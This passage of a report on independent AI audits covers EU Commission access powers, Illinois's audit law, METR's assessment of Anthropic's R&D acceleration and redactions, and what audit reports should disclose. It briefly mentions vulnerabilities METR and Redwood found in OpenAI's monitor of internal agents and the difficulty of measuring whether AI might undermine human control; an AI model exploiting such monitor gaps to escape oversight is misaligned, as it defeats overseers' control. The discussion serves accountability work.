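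The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows a request to cover weights, which Article 92 does not name, as well as source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during use. A request can extend to all the access the company's own employees have. The company must not impose limits that materially impede an appropriate evaluation, and the Commission can require it to stop logging the evaluators' activity.

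These powers belong to the Commission and to experts it appoints, so a hospital or a criminal defendant cannot use them. When it judges an expert's independence, the Commission must consider contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. This reduces conflicts of interest but may make it harder to appoint evaluators who know the companies' systems well.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, so it gives an outside auditor no legal right to demand code or weights from a company that has not signed it.

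### Independent audits in Illinois

Illinois will require annual audits of large developers of advanced AI models. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor will check whether the developer complies with the law and assess its internal controls. This is mainly an audit of the company, whereas the EU rules for general-purpose models allow the Commission to examine the model itself.

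According to WSGR Data Advisor, a legal publication, the developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. That standard does not guarantee access to code or weights. Test logs may be enough to check whether a developer ran the evaluations it promised. To check whether it evaluated the same model it released, an auditor might reasonably ask to run the model.

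McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before it became law, reports that the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer beyond the fee, and that the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor must also follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, found no provision explicitly giving any state body the right to see an unredacted audit report. The developer must keep each unredacted report for as long as it deploys an advanced model and for five years afterwards, but officials may be unable to check what it removed from the public version.

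### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Auditors cannot answer some questions about a company by testing its models. METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models and how much of the increase came from AI, so its staff used outside-the-box access, reviewing internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use between August and October 2026.

They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's own version of a benchmark index were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny reports that other analyses of the scores gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that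 AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

Readers can examine only part of the basis for these conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

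Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and improving its models' abilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on this, so the assessment is not evidence either way. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies.

Access to internal records exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic privately gave a central estimate just below two but considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement matched the central estimate but left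 out the uncertainty. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

An earlier review by METR (2026) found a simpler mistake in Anthropic's February risk report, which had counted one missing survey answer as negative. METR accepted the report's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but only because other evidence supported it, as it judged the report's own evidence inadequate.

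### What an audit report must state

An audit report should give enough detail for readers to judge how likely the auditor was to find a defect. It should state

- the version of the system and the dates of the audit;
- the access the auditor had, including whether they could run or alter the system;
- the methods, with the number of queries or the share of the code the auditor read closely;
- the hours of work and the computing power used;
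- the controls, meaning tests on sound systems and on systems with planted defects, and their results;
- every request that the owner refused or restricted;
- any redactions, who chose them, and whether the conclusions depend on them;
- who paid, and any other ties between the auditor and the owner.

The controls help readers interpret both positive and negative findings. If the auditor's method found eight of ten planted defects and raised one false alarm on ten sound systems, readers can roughly estimate its error rates.

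Some reports already include parts of this list. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, gives the dates of the assessment and states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes the non-public evidence behind Anthropic's February report and says METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

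A report should also distinguish repairs the auditor has tested from those the owner has only announced. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found vulnerabilities in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected the live system, but METR has not verified this.

Disclosing a test's methods does not always let others repeat it. Solaiman pointed out that reproducing a test may require the model's weights, and that inconsistent methods make results hard to compare. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies should publish more of the evidence itself. In her view, there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, so outside auditors have no agreed standard to apply.

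METR's experience supports her argument. METR found that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what it meant. If Anthropic will not publish that evidence, it could give a second evaluator the same access and let the two reach their conclusions separately.
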